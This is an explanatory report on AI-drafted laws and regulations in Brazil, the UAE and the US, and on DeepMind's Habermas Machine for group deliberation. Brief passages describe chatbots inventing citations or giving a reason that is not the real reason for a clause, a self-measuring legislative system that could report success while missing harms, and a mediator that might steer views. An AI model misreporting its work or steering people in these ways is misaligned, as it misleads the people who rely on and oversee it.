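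The exception for negligence may matter more to residents, because it partly reverses what Rosário had asked for. He wanted to ban the charge, but the law allows it when a user has not taken "adequate" security measures. The law does not define "adequate", so a family without a lock on its meter box might still have to pay.

*Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that Rosário submitted the draft unchanged. The council's staff then turned it into an amendment to a 1987 water law and replaced "owner" with "user", which presumably extended it to tenants who pay the water bill. They also noticed that the justification broke off mid-sentence, because ChatGPT had reached its length limit. Rosário had missed this, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), and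 went back to the chatbot for a complete version.

Two further reviews considered only whether the bill was lawful, not whether 30 days was a good deadline. The council's legal office noted in *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023) that the user is normally responsible for a meter, though a law could transfer that responsibility to the city. ChatGPT's justification had stated as fact that DMAE was responsible, and the drafting staff left that text unchanged. The constitution and justice committee then cleared the bill by seven votes to none, including Rosário's vote in favor (*Parecer CCJ* (2023)). All 36 members of the council approved the bill in October.

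### Why Rosário kept it secret

The law took effect on 23 November 2023, and six days later Rosário revealed on social media that AI had written it. He told Jeantet and Savarese that the bill would never have reached a vote if he had said so earlier, and that residents should not lose a useful law because AI wrote it. He also wanted to start a debate, and had chosen a dull subject that would pass easily. The unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence of how a council would treat an AI-written law on rents or policing.

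Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, first called the episode a "dangerous precedent" because more complex laws could follow, though he acknowledged that no rule forbade drafting a law with AI. By the next day he had read more and changed his mind, concluding that the practice would be a trend. Other councillors felt duped, and one, João Bosco Vaz, wanted the council to revoke the law.

Rosário has a point, since the bill was short enough for anyone to read and a clause is no better or worse because a machine wrote it. But councillors who vote on a colleague's bill probably assume that he has thought about each clause and can defend it. Rosário couldn't, and he didn't tell them that AI had written the bill, which was the fact most likely to make them check it.

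### How the UAE's system is supposed to work

On 14 April 2025 the UAE cabinet approved what it calls a regulatory intelligence ecosystem and a Regulatory Intelligence Office, within the cabinet's General Secretariat, to lead the work. Officials said the growing number of regulations, some overlapping or repetitive, had become very hard to monitor and update. In the Financial Times article *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025), AI researchers said the plan went further than anything elsewhere, but that details were scant.

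Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* and an official account, UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), describe the main steps. Suppose a law bans outdoor construction work on summer afternoons.

1. A database links federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. An official could look up the ban and find the court cases about it and the permits of the building sites it affects.
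2. The system measures the law's effects on the economy and society in real time, for example by tracking how long buildings take to finish.
3. AI looks for gaps and conflicts and suggests an amendment, such as starting the ban an hour later. It also simulates the effects before anyone adopts the change.
4. Specialists review the draft, and human legislators approve and issue it.

The amended law then goes into the database and the measuring starts again. The plan also includes enforcement through direct links to government databases that would "automatically achieve legislative compliance".

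### The white paper, and what exists so far

In January 2026 the government presented a white paper on the system at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The General Secretariat wrote it with the consultancy PwC and the AI company Presight. The paper's main addition is a "Unified Regulatory Digital Twin", a live digital copy of all the country's regulations. According to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the twin would monitor changes, propose amendments and simulate their impact. It would also cover the country's financial free zones, which have their own commercial laws (Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*).

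The paper also sets out a framework called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, under which AI assists legislators but people make the decision at every critical point. A separate procedure governs how officials propose, evaluate, pilot and deploy new uses of AI within the system.

Little of this is in operation yet. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said in November 2026 that the government was still developing the system and hoped to make it available to public bodies, legislators and lawyers in 2027, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Official accounts up to that November mention no law drafted by the system.

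Two related projects are further along. In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved an AI adviser with 32 specialised assistants, which analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, is working with OpenAI to turn regulations into rules that software can apply. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes a pilot that already checks food imports against existing rules but doesn't write new ones.

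The UAE government's best-known figure, that AI will speed up lawmaking by "up to 70%", is a target with no minimum, and the government has published no measured saving. In *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, Schneier and Sanders argue that people spend much longer amending a law and agreeing on its content than drafting it, even when only a small group of rulers has to agree.

Suppose a law takes 40 weeks: 10 for research and drafting, 10 for assessing its effects, and 20 for review, negotiation and approval. A 70% cut would leave 12 weeks. Even if AI did the first two stages instantly, people would have to fit the remaining 20 weeks of work into 12. Meeting the full target could therefore weaken the human review that the white paper promises. The paper does put coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", which is the better priority.

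The UAE was already changing its laws quickly while the AI system was still under development. Al Hammadi told the Davos forum that the country had changed 90% of its laws in the past four years (Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026)). Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects the system to make rules change even more often. Reviewers would then have more proposals to read and less time for each, and, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, effective authority would shift to the software that wrote them.

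### Who decides what counts as success

Under the white paper's plan, the system would monitor laws against "defined metrics", which somebody has to define. The summer ban looks like a failure if the measure is the number of buildings finished on time and a success if it is heatstroke among workers, though both measurements could be accurate. A system built to increase the number of buildings finished on time would tend to suggest a shorter ban.

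The first measure is easier to collect because a permit database automatically records when a building is late, while a labourer who feels faint and sits down in the shade may not appear in any record. Al Hammadi said in November that a law should be judged by its effect on people's quality of life. This is a reasonable aim, but it gives little guidance until someone decides whose quality of life to measure and whether a labourer's afternoon rest matters more than finishing a hotel.

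Elected governments choose self-serving measures too, but an opposition can propose others and voters can remove the government. Schneier and Sanders point out that the UAE is a federation of monarchies that does not directly elect its legislators. Its Federal National Council discusses federal bills but cannot block them. The rulers and the officials they appoint can therefore choose the measure among themselves, and Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI would give them new tools to enact and enforce the policies they already prefer.

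The government's partners may also influence the choice. Presight belongs to G42, an AI group headed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family (The Decoder). PwC, which is helping to design the system, also sells tax and legal services to companies that have to obey the laws. There is no evidence that either firm has steered the measures in its own favour, but a government that wanted independent advice on them would need to ask someone else.

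Better measurement could still help people who have no vote. A government without competitive elections has few reliable ways to learn what its residents dislike. The plan includes public opinion in the system's data, and Schneier and Sanders are most intrigued by its promise of "interactive platforms" for comments on legislation. If hundreds of workers reported that foremen were ignoring the summer ban, the government might act. But it would also be free to ignore them, and workers who feared for their jobs might not write in.

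### The argument that lawmakers already delegate drafting

Schneier and Sanders defend AI drafting in principle. They argue that lawmakers have long relied on staffers, interns and lobbyists to write for them, and that some now use AI for the same work. Rosário likewise told a Brazilian newspaper that councillors often copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and that he thought ChatGPT did this in its own way.

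This defence works well against the objection that a law is illegitimate because its sponsor did not write it. A rule that lawmakers must draft their own bills would invalidate a large share of existing legislation and probably make the rest worse. The defence is weaker on whether the lawmaker can find out why a clause is there. If one of Rosário's six staff had written the bill, Rosário could have asked where the 30-day deadline came from. If he had copied it from another city, he could have phoned to ask whether the water department there ever met the deadline. ChatGPT would also have given him a reason, but not necessarily the real reason it chose 30 days.

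Comparing ChatGPT with lobbyists is harder, because lobbyists have clients and ChatGPT had none with an interest in water meters. An AI draft could well be fairer than one from a company that sells them. But councillors who know that a meter company wrote a bill can look for clauses that would sell more meters, and Porto Alegre's councillors did not know that ChatGPT had written theirs. Schneier and Sanders approve of how Rosário used ChatGPT but think he should have disclosed it before the vote.

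They also note that AI could write separate rules for thousands of special cases, whereas an intern would have time to write far fewer. The political scientist Amy McKay uses the term "microlegislation" for loopholes so small that readers may miss them until they take effect. Rosário's bill was short enough for anyone to read in a few minutes. Few people would read all of a licensing code with 3,000 special rules for different kinds of shop, so whoever instructed the AI could hide a favour for a friend's bakery in it.

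Porto Alegre still had experienced drafters who could catch the broken justification and fit the bill into the older law. Rosário hoped his experiment would show that government could use AI instead of so many employees. If a city closed its drafting office for that reason, it would lose the people most likely to notice the next mistake. Wuttke and colleagues warn about this dependency.

### When the system that drafts the law also measures it

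ChatGPT's only role in Porto Alegre's water meter law was to draft the text, and residents can see whether a new meter arrives within 30 days. The UAE's digital twin would propose an amendment, predict its effects and later report whether the prediction came true, so an error in its data could affect all three steps.

If the twin has no data on heat illness, it could suggest a shorter summer ban, predict no harm to workers and later detect none. Every figure in its report could be correct. The officials reviewing the next amendment would see a record of successful predictions, which would seem a good reason to trust the system more.

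Measuring in real time doesn't show what caused a change. If builders finish sooner after the ban gets shorter, the reason could be a cool summer or cheaper steel. A fairer test would shorten the ban in one emirate first and compare it with the others. The UAE has some experience of trying things out before regulating them, since its legislation lab tested self-driving vehicles before they began commercial service.

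Ministries have always assessed their own laws, often generously. Software could improve on that by recording a prediction before a law passes, when nobody can yet adjust the prediction to fit the result. This would be most useful if the government published the prediction and the measure at the same time.

*Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025) recommends regular audits of the models and their data under independent oversight, a record of who approved what, and compulsory human review at each stage. Such an audit could find biased data or a faulty model, but it could still miss heatstroke among workers if the auditors checked only the measures the government had chosen. Someone outside the system would have to collect other data and be free to publish them. Hospital doctors, for example, could count the workers they treat for heatstroke each summer.

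## AI-drafted regulations and bills in the United States

U.S. federal agencies and congressional offices have begun to draft legal texts with chatbots. An agency has to justify a regulation in writing, and a court can strike it down if the justification is poor. Congress does not have to justify an ordinary statute this way, so it depends heavily on its own lawyers to find drafting mistakes before members vote.

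### How an agency makes a regulation

If the Department of Transportation wants to require a new kind of brake on trucks, its staff write a proposed rule and estimate the costs and benefits. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft if the rule is important enough. The department then publishes the proposal and invites public comments. After considering them, it publishes a final rule with its reasons, and a truck company that objects can challenge the rule in court. Repealing a regulation normally takes the same steps.

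Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", as Ascher explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026). For example, a court could strike down a brake rule if the department that wrote it ignored evidence that the brakes fail in cold weather, or relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider. Judges test the department's own explanation against the evidence it had, which is one reason final rules often run to hundreds of pages.

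### The plan to write transport rules with Gemini

In December 2025 more than 100 of the department's employees attended a demonstration of Gemini, Google's LLM. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, according to ProPublica, which interviewed six staff members and saw department records. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the text that an agency publishes for comment. One employee recalled that the document lacked the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

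According to another recollection of the demonstration, the presenter called most of the text in these documents' preambles "word salad". Agencies use the preamble to give the reasons that a court will examine.

At a meeting in January 2026, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he told colleagues that the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not need them to be perfect or even very good.

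Faster drafting could be valuable because a complex regulation can take years to write, which delays safety improvements such as better truck brakes. But the 30-day target covers only the first stages, and the later ones can also be slow. The U.S. Department of Transportation proposed *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a rule about how the department makes rules, in May 2025. It received 18 comments in a month and published the final version, with a few changes, in April 2026. An instant first draft would not have shortened those eleven months, though Gemini might have helped staff answer the comments.

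The same rule requires an extra round of public comment for regulations that cost the economy at least $100 million a year. It also requires the department to identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens for repeal whenever it issues a significant new regulation. Repeals also need written justifications, so the department has a reason to want many drafts quickly.

Staff objected that rule writers need to know the subject, the existing regulations and the case law, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules, though he had left in August 2025, before the plan existed. A stronger objection is that the department may have too few people to check the drafts. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office,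 including more than 100 lawyers.

#### The August 2026 policy, and what the department has issued

The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy, dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. It does not specify how much the reviewer must check. An employee could spend three weeks testing the reasoning in a 300-page draft or an afternoon looking for typing errors, and either might count as a review. The policy's effective date is still a placeholder, "JULY XX, 2026", which a careful reviewer would have filled in.

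The department will also delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first move anything that counts as an official record to a proper archive. If they failed to, a court hearing a challenge a year later could not see the department's prompts to Gemini, or which objections in Gemini's output the staff had ignored.

One staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. As of December 2026, web searches turn up no report that the department has issued that rule or any other drafted under the plan. This is weak evidence that none has been issued, because an agency may be able to publish such a rule without mentioning AI. Ascher notes that the law does not obviously require agencies to disclose every use of AI.

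### DOGE's tool for choosing rules to repeal

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. DOGE expected AI to save 93% of the working hours involved.

Its tool, SweetREX, was named after its creator, a third-year economics undergraduate. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking, says the software could handle nearly the whole process, from picking regulations to eliminate and drafting the proposals to analysing the public comments and writing the final rules. Each agency would decide how much human oversight to add.

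James Goodwin and Arvind Salem report in *FAR from the APA* (Notice & Comment) that DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. Staff who disagreed with one of its recommendations had to justify their objection in writing.

This requirement shifted practical authority to the software, though the department kept formal authority. Suppose a housing lawyer has a week to review 200 recommendations and can agree with one in a moment but must write a two-page memo to disagree. If the lawyer doubts thirty of them, they might contest only the worst five. The department could have avoided this bias by requiring a written reason for every repeal as well as every objection.

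Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* defends a narrower use, in which AI searches the federal code for duplication and rules that go beyond what Congress authorised. Software is well suited to flagging such rules because a lawyer can then check them, for example by comparing two similar rules to see whether one is redundant. But a search of the code cannot settle whether a useful rule is worth its cost. For example, requiring smoke alarms in rented homes costs landlords money, and the search cannot determine how much weight to give tenants' safety.

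The idea of using AI to help repeal regulations has outlasted DOGE, which Ascher was calling "erstwhile" by February 2026. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents.

### Bills written with chatbots in Congress

Congressional staff use chatbots largely as they see fit. One Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. His subcommittee also used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and questions for them. Another aide uses Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to look up a reporter's email address but has chosen not to use it to write anything in her boss's name. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* found no regulations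 that restrict the use of AI in writing laws or require a human drafter.

Many AI-drafted bills go to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the office now spends more time repairing these drafts than it would need to write the bills from scratch.

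#### The office's workload

The office was under pressure before chatbots arrived. The table combines figures from *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025), the testimony the office's head gave to a House subcommittee in April 2025. The staffing figures are for the second year of each Congress.

| Congress | Bills introduced in the House | Lawyers in the office | Their average experience |
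|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 7,401 | 47 | 15.5 years |
| 116th (2019–20) | 9,067 | 53 | 12.8 years |
| 117th (2021–22) | 9,709 | 59 | 12.3 years |
| 118th (2023–24) | 10,564 | 68 | 11.4 years |

Most of the increase in bills came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI cannot have caused most of it. The office also hired fast enough to keep up, with about 157 introduced bills per lawyer in the first of these Congresses and 155 in the last. But it lost experience, which matters more if the job is to find subtle mistakes in someone else's text. By 2025, according to Stan, 58% of the office's 78 lawyers had served for less than ten years.

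In 2023 and 2024 the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for every one that members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. Requests rose 72%, to 5,623, in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. Chatbots may have contributed by making it easy to produce a draft, but Burke did not attribute the increase to them in testimony.

To save time, the office created a "formatting only" track, which lets a congressional office that already has a text ask the lawyers to put it into proper form without legal review. This is sensible for a bill that a member introduces mainly to make a point. It also means a chatbot's draft can come back looking like a professional bill even though none of the lawyers has checked what it would do.

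#### How good the evidence is

Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office and four congressional staff members who take part in drafting. The claim about repair time comes from one person who has advised the office on technology. Politico withheld the names of several people because they lacked permission to speak publicly.

The claim is plausible, but the interviews do not measure it. Lawyers are likely to remember the drafts that caused them the most trouble, and they may never learn that a clean draft came from a chatbot because they have no reason to ask. The office could test the claim by recording the hours it spends on similar requests, some with an AI draft attached and some with only a description of what the member wants.

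#### How one word changes who is covered

Stan describes the typical errors as small and consequential. For example, a bill offering school grants to states might define "states" as the 50 states, which would leave out Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, perhaps without the sponsor noticing. Staff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots also sometimes cite bills that do not exist. A lawyer can catch those errors by looking up the bills.

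A wrong conjunction is harder to spot. Suppose a member wants free bus travel for anyone who is over 65 or has a disability, and the chatbot writes:

*A person is eligible if the person (1) is over 65 years of age; and (2) has a disability.*

If a town has 2,000 people over 65 and 900 people with disabilities, and 500 people are in both groups, the rule the member intended would cover 2,400 people (2,000 + 900 − 500). The draft would cover only the 500 who meet both conditions, so the other 1,900 would have to keep paying.

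Both versions are grammatical and describe a policy that somebody might want, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by knowing what the member intended. This may be why repairs take so long. A lawyer who starts from scratch asks the member's staff whom the bill should cover and writes that down, but one who receives ten pages from a chatbot has to ask the same question about every condition, and the staff may not know the answer for conditions the chatbot supplied.

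### Whether courts would strike down an AI-drafted rule

The mistake in the bus bill could stay in law for years, because correcting a statute usually takes another act of Congress. A similar mistake in a regulation is easier to challenge. If the department said it wanted to help everyone over 65 and then excluded most of them, its reasons would not support its rule. Even Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports AI, expects that a court could strike down a rule full of errors, even if the errors were minor and easy to correct.

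Ascher's more ambitious argument would apply even to a rule without errors. The law requires the agency to weigh the relevant factors, explain its decision and respond to comments. An official who only proofreads Gemini's output has arguably done none of these things, so the agency would have to confirm independently that the reasoning is sound. That could take about as much human judgement as writing an ordinary rule. Ascher calls such arguments reasonable but untested.

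An agency could reasonably reply that senior officials have never written every page they approve. As Goodwin and Salem note, courts are also reluctant to examine what was in an official's mind. Judges look at the agency's process instead, so a well-supported rule might survive even if the official who signed it gave it very little thought. The outcome could depend on whether the challengers obtained evidence of how the agency worked, such as notes recording that a general counsel asked for rules that are merely "good enough".

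Goodwin and Salem also warn that an LLM might give weight to something the law forbids the agency to consider, such as a stereotype about people who live in public housing, without mentioning it in the explanation. They want agencies to obtain information about how a model was trained. But agencies usually buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which leave them little power to demand more than other customers get. Goodwin and Salem therefore recommend slower, negotiated contracts. These would help, although even complete training records would probably not reveal why Gemini had chosen a particular clause.

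In *Some First Principles*, Ascher proposes that agencies not use an LLM where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can read one court decision and confirm that a draft rule complies with it, but confirming that the rule complies with every relevant decision would mean redoing the research. The pace of human review would then limit how many drafts an agency could use, and Zerzan's plan for "flooding the zone" would quickly reach that limit. If the department ignored that limit and a court struck down the brake rule two years later, the department would have to start again and the 20-minute draft would have saved no time.

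### The line between assisting and replacing a lawmaker

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. A law that broke this rule would be invalid, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature and then voters' approval. Krell chose a constitutional amendment partly because she wants voters to discuss the role of AI.

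The proposal is narrower than a ban on AI drafting, and legislators could still use AI for research and to compare or summarise laws. Krell did not explain how anyone would show that AI had replaced a person's judgement. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asks how lawmakers could distinguish such replacement from permitted assistance, and says a ban has to be precise about what it forbids and whom it covers.

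Counting the words that AI wrote would not answer Calo's question. A group of legislators might spend four months agreeing on a 5% limit on yearly rent increases, with an exception for new buildings, and then have a chatbot write the bill. The chatbot would have written every word, but people would have made the decisions. Another legislator might ask a chatbot to compare ten ways of limiting rents, adopt the one it ranks first and write the bill by hand. In that case the chatbot would have chosen the policy, even though it wrote none of the text and the legislator could describe the whole exchange as research.

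A better test would be whether a legislator knew about each important choice in the bill and had a reason for it. Ramiro Rosário would have failed it on the 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre's water meter law. But the test is hard to apply afterwards, because a legislator can delete the chat and invent a reason. It is also unclear whose judgement would count. California has 120 legislators, and a committee might spend hours debating a clause that its sponsor accepted from a chatbot without considering it.

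The penalty would also give a landlord accused of breaking the rent limit a strong motive to demand the sponsor's chat history. Even if a court found that AI had decided only the exception for new buildings, tenants might lose the whole law. Under a rule like Krell's, legislators would have a reason to hide their use of AI, since disclosing it could provide evidence against the law. Several have so far been open about it. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in Arizona's legislature, disclosed that ChatGPT helped him draft part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes, and Clyde Vanel in New York and Ro Khanna in Congress have made similar disclosures.

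Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sees a drawback in restricting AI too tightly, because AI might reduce human mistakes and prejudices in lawmaking. He also worries that legislators who rely on it too much will stop thinking problems through, and Calo fears that some will never learn to write laws.

A legislature could address much of this before the vote with rules that require sponsors to disclose AI drafting, keep their exchanges with the AI, and explain the main provisions to a committee. A sponsor who could not say why the bus bill requires both old age and a disability would then have to find out, and could change "and" to "or" while the bill was still a draft.

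## The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for groups that disagree

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, writes statements for small groups of people who disagree. Group members can criticise the text and vote on the result. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. In one, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. A lot of later work builds on this design or criticises it, including *Habermolt* (2026), in which AI agents deliberate in people's place.

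### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together: mass participation, careful deliberation, and equality between participants. Suppose a town has to decide whether to close its main street to cars. A referendum lets everyone vote and counts each vote equally, but most voters will spend little time on the arguments. An online forum lets everyone argue, but people with free time or an organised group behind them can dominate it. An assembly of 50 residents chosen by lot can hear each member and think the question through, but the town's other 20,000 residents take no part.

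Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* whether AI could ease this conflict. Their example is the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates produced a formula through several rounds of consultation, and both medical staff and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years. Part of the difficulty is that somebody has to take in what everyone thinks and propose wording they might accept, which a human mediator can do for five people but not for a thousand.

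### From five opinions to one statement

The machine copies a method called caucus mediation, in which a mediator talks to each side privately before making a proposal. Participants never talk to one another. Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, which was one of the questions in the study. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
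2. A language model reads the five opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the sixteen.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these winners themselves.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the statement that came top. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
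7. The participants vote between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an LLM that DeepMind introduced in 2022. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on how earlier participants had ranked statements. The second model gives every statement a score *r* for each person. The estimated probability that a person prefers statement A to statement B is then:

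*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

#### Counting the rankings with the Schulze method

The software uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. This voting rule compares the statements two at a time. Suppose the machine had written only three statements. Statement A supports lowering the voting age to 16 in all elections, B supports lowering it only in local elections, and C supports keeping it at 18.

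| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

Three people prefer B to A (the two who like C best and the one who likes B best), so B beats A 3-2. B also beats C 3-2. B wins the election because it beats both rivals, although only one person ranked it first.

The compromise, B, would have lost under other voting rules. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie and B would come last. Under the ranked-choice rule that some American cities use, B would drop out first, its one supporter's vote would pass to A, and A would win 3-2.

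The Schulze method also suits a machine that may write nearly the same statement several times. If three people want votes at 16 and the machine offers three almost identical versions of A, each version could get one first choice and lose to C, which has two. In pairwise comparisons, each version of A still beats C 3-2. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest win.

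#### An election in which nobody has voted yet

The rankings in step 4 are predictions, so the election is simulated. Suppose the model mispredicted the fifth person in the example, who really ranks A first, then B, then C. With the true ranking, A would beat both B and C 3-2, so that single error would have made the machine choose a different statement from the group's real winner.

Voting in steps 5 to 7 is a partial safeguard. Participants can reject a bad statement if a better one is on the list, but they cannot choose a statement that the machine discarded before anyone saw it. The group formally makes the decision, but the system has some real power over it because it controls the options.

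When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election, which uses the predicted rankings, contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The small model that predicted the rankings did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model without special training for the task.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran several experiments, each with a different comparison.

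| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | One statement by the machine and one by a person | 56% preferred the machine's |
| Main test | 1,692 in 349 groups | Initial and revised statements, and views before and after | 64–68% preferred the revised one, and agreement rose by 6–9 points |
| Critiques withheld | 245 in 50 groups | Revisions by a machine that saw the critiques and one that did not | Groups ranked the first kind higher |
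| Opinions only | 372 in 75 groups | Views before and after rating each other's opinions | Agreement did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Views before and after, in a representative sample | Similar to the main test |

#### Against human mediators

In each group of six, the researchers picked one person at random to be the mediator. This person got training and a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the human mediators' in 56% of comparisons. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

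The lead is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. An experienced labour negotiator might have done better. The test also had no critique stage, so it did not show how well the machine or the human mediators respond to objections. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel found no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

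The machine's speed may matter more than its lead in quality. It wrote each statement in seconds, while the people needed several minutes.

#### Whether the groups became less divided

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed. A 3-2 split scores 20 points, and a 4-1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average in the main test, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first of the test's three cohorts, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

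Groups that only rated each other's opinions did not move closer together, so reading other people's opinions does not explain the change. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers saw similar movement in discussions where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so a good compromise text might bring people together whether a person or an AI writes it.

Most people kept their views. In 60% of rounds, participants reported no change, and in 30% they reported moving closer to the group.

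#### How much weight minorities received

To measure whose opinions the statements reflected, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They drew a line between a sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, and found where each opinion and each group statement fell along it. They then calculated which mixture of minority and majority opinions would best match the position of the statement:

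position of the statement = *w* × minority position + (1 − *w*) × majority position

People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the initial statements gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. On a scale from 0 (the minority's position) to 100 (the majority's), the average statement moved from 71 to 64. This is probably because the first statement leans towards the majority, so the minority has more to object to, and the machine takes those objections into account.

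This is good evidence that the machine does not simply side with the majority, but the measure is rough. Positions on the line explain only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. They also do not show whether a statement kept a minority's reasons. For example, a statement might include a parent's opposition to votes at 16 but leave out their concern about pressure from teachers.

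When a group started out divided, the majority grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

#### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform for paid research. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that finds members for citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups.

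Views shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions, though the evidence for three of these shifts was weaker. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Nobody seemed to change their mind about Brexit.

The machine might have steered people towards the views it learned in training. The researchers found no statistically significant link between how far its statements leaned to one side and how far people moved that way, but the estimate was slightly positive, so a small effect remains possible. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so the results cannot show whether people would have moved just as far in an ordinary discussion.

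It also left out the stage in which a real assembly hears from experts. The machine does not check facts, so if all five people in a group believed that prisons cost taxpayers almost nothing, the group statement could have repeated that claim.

These participants had all signed up for the study. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany that found them less willing to join deliberation run by AI.

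### Whether agreement is the right goal

The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe thinks AI can help deliberation but doubts the value of using it to generate consensus. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not want people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus. For Habermas, the right kind of discussion requires some consensus beforehand.

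The objection matters in practice because a statement can win approval by avoiding the dispute. All five people might endorse a statement that young people deserve a voice and that schools should teach more about politics. The voting age would then stay at 18, as two of them wanted, and the two who wanted it lowered to 16 would have endorsed a statement that does not mention the voting age.

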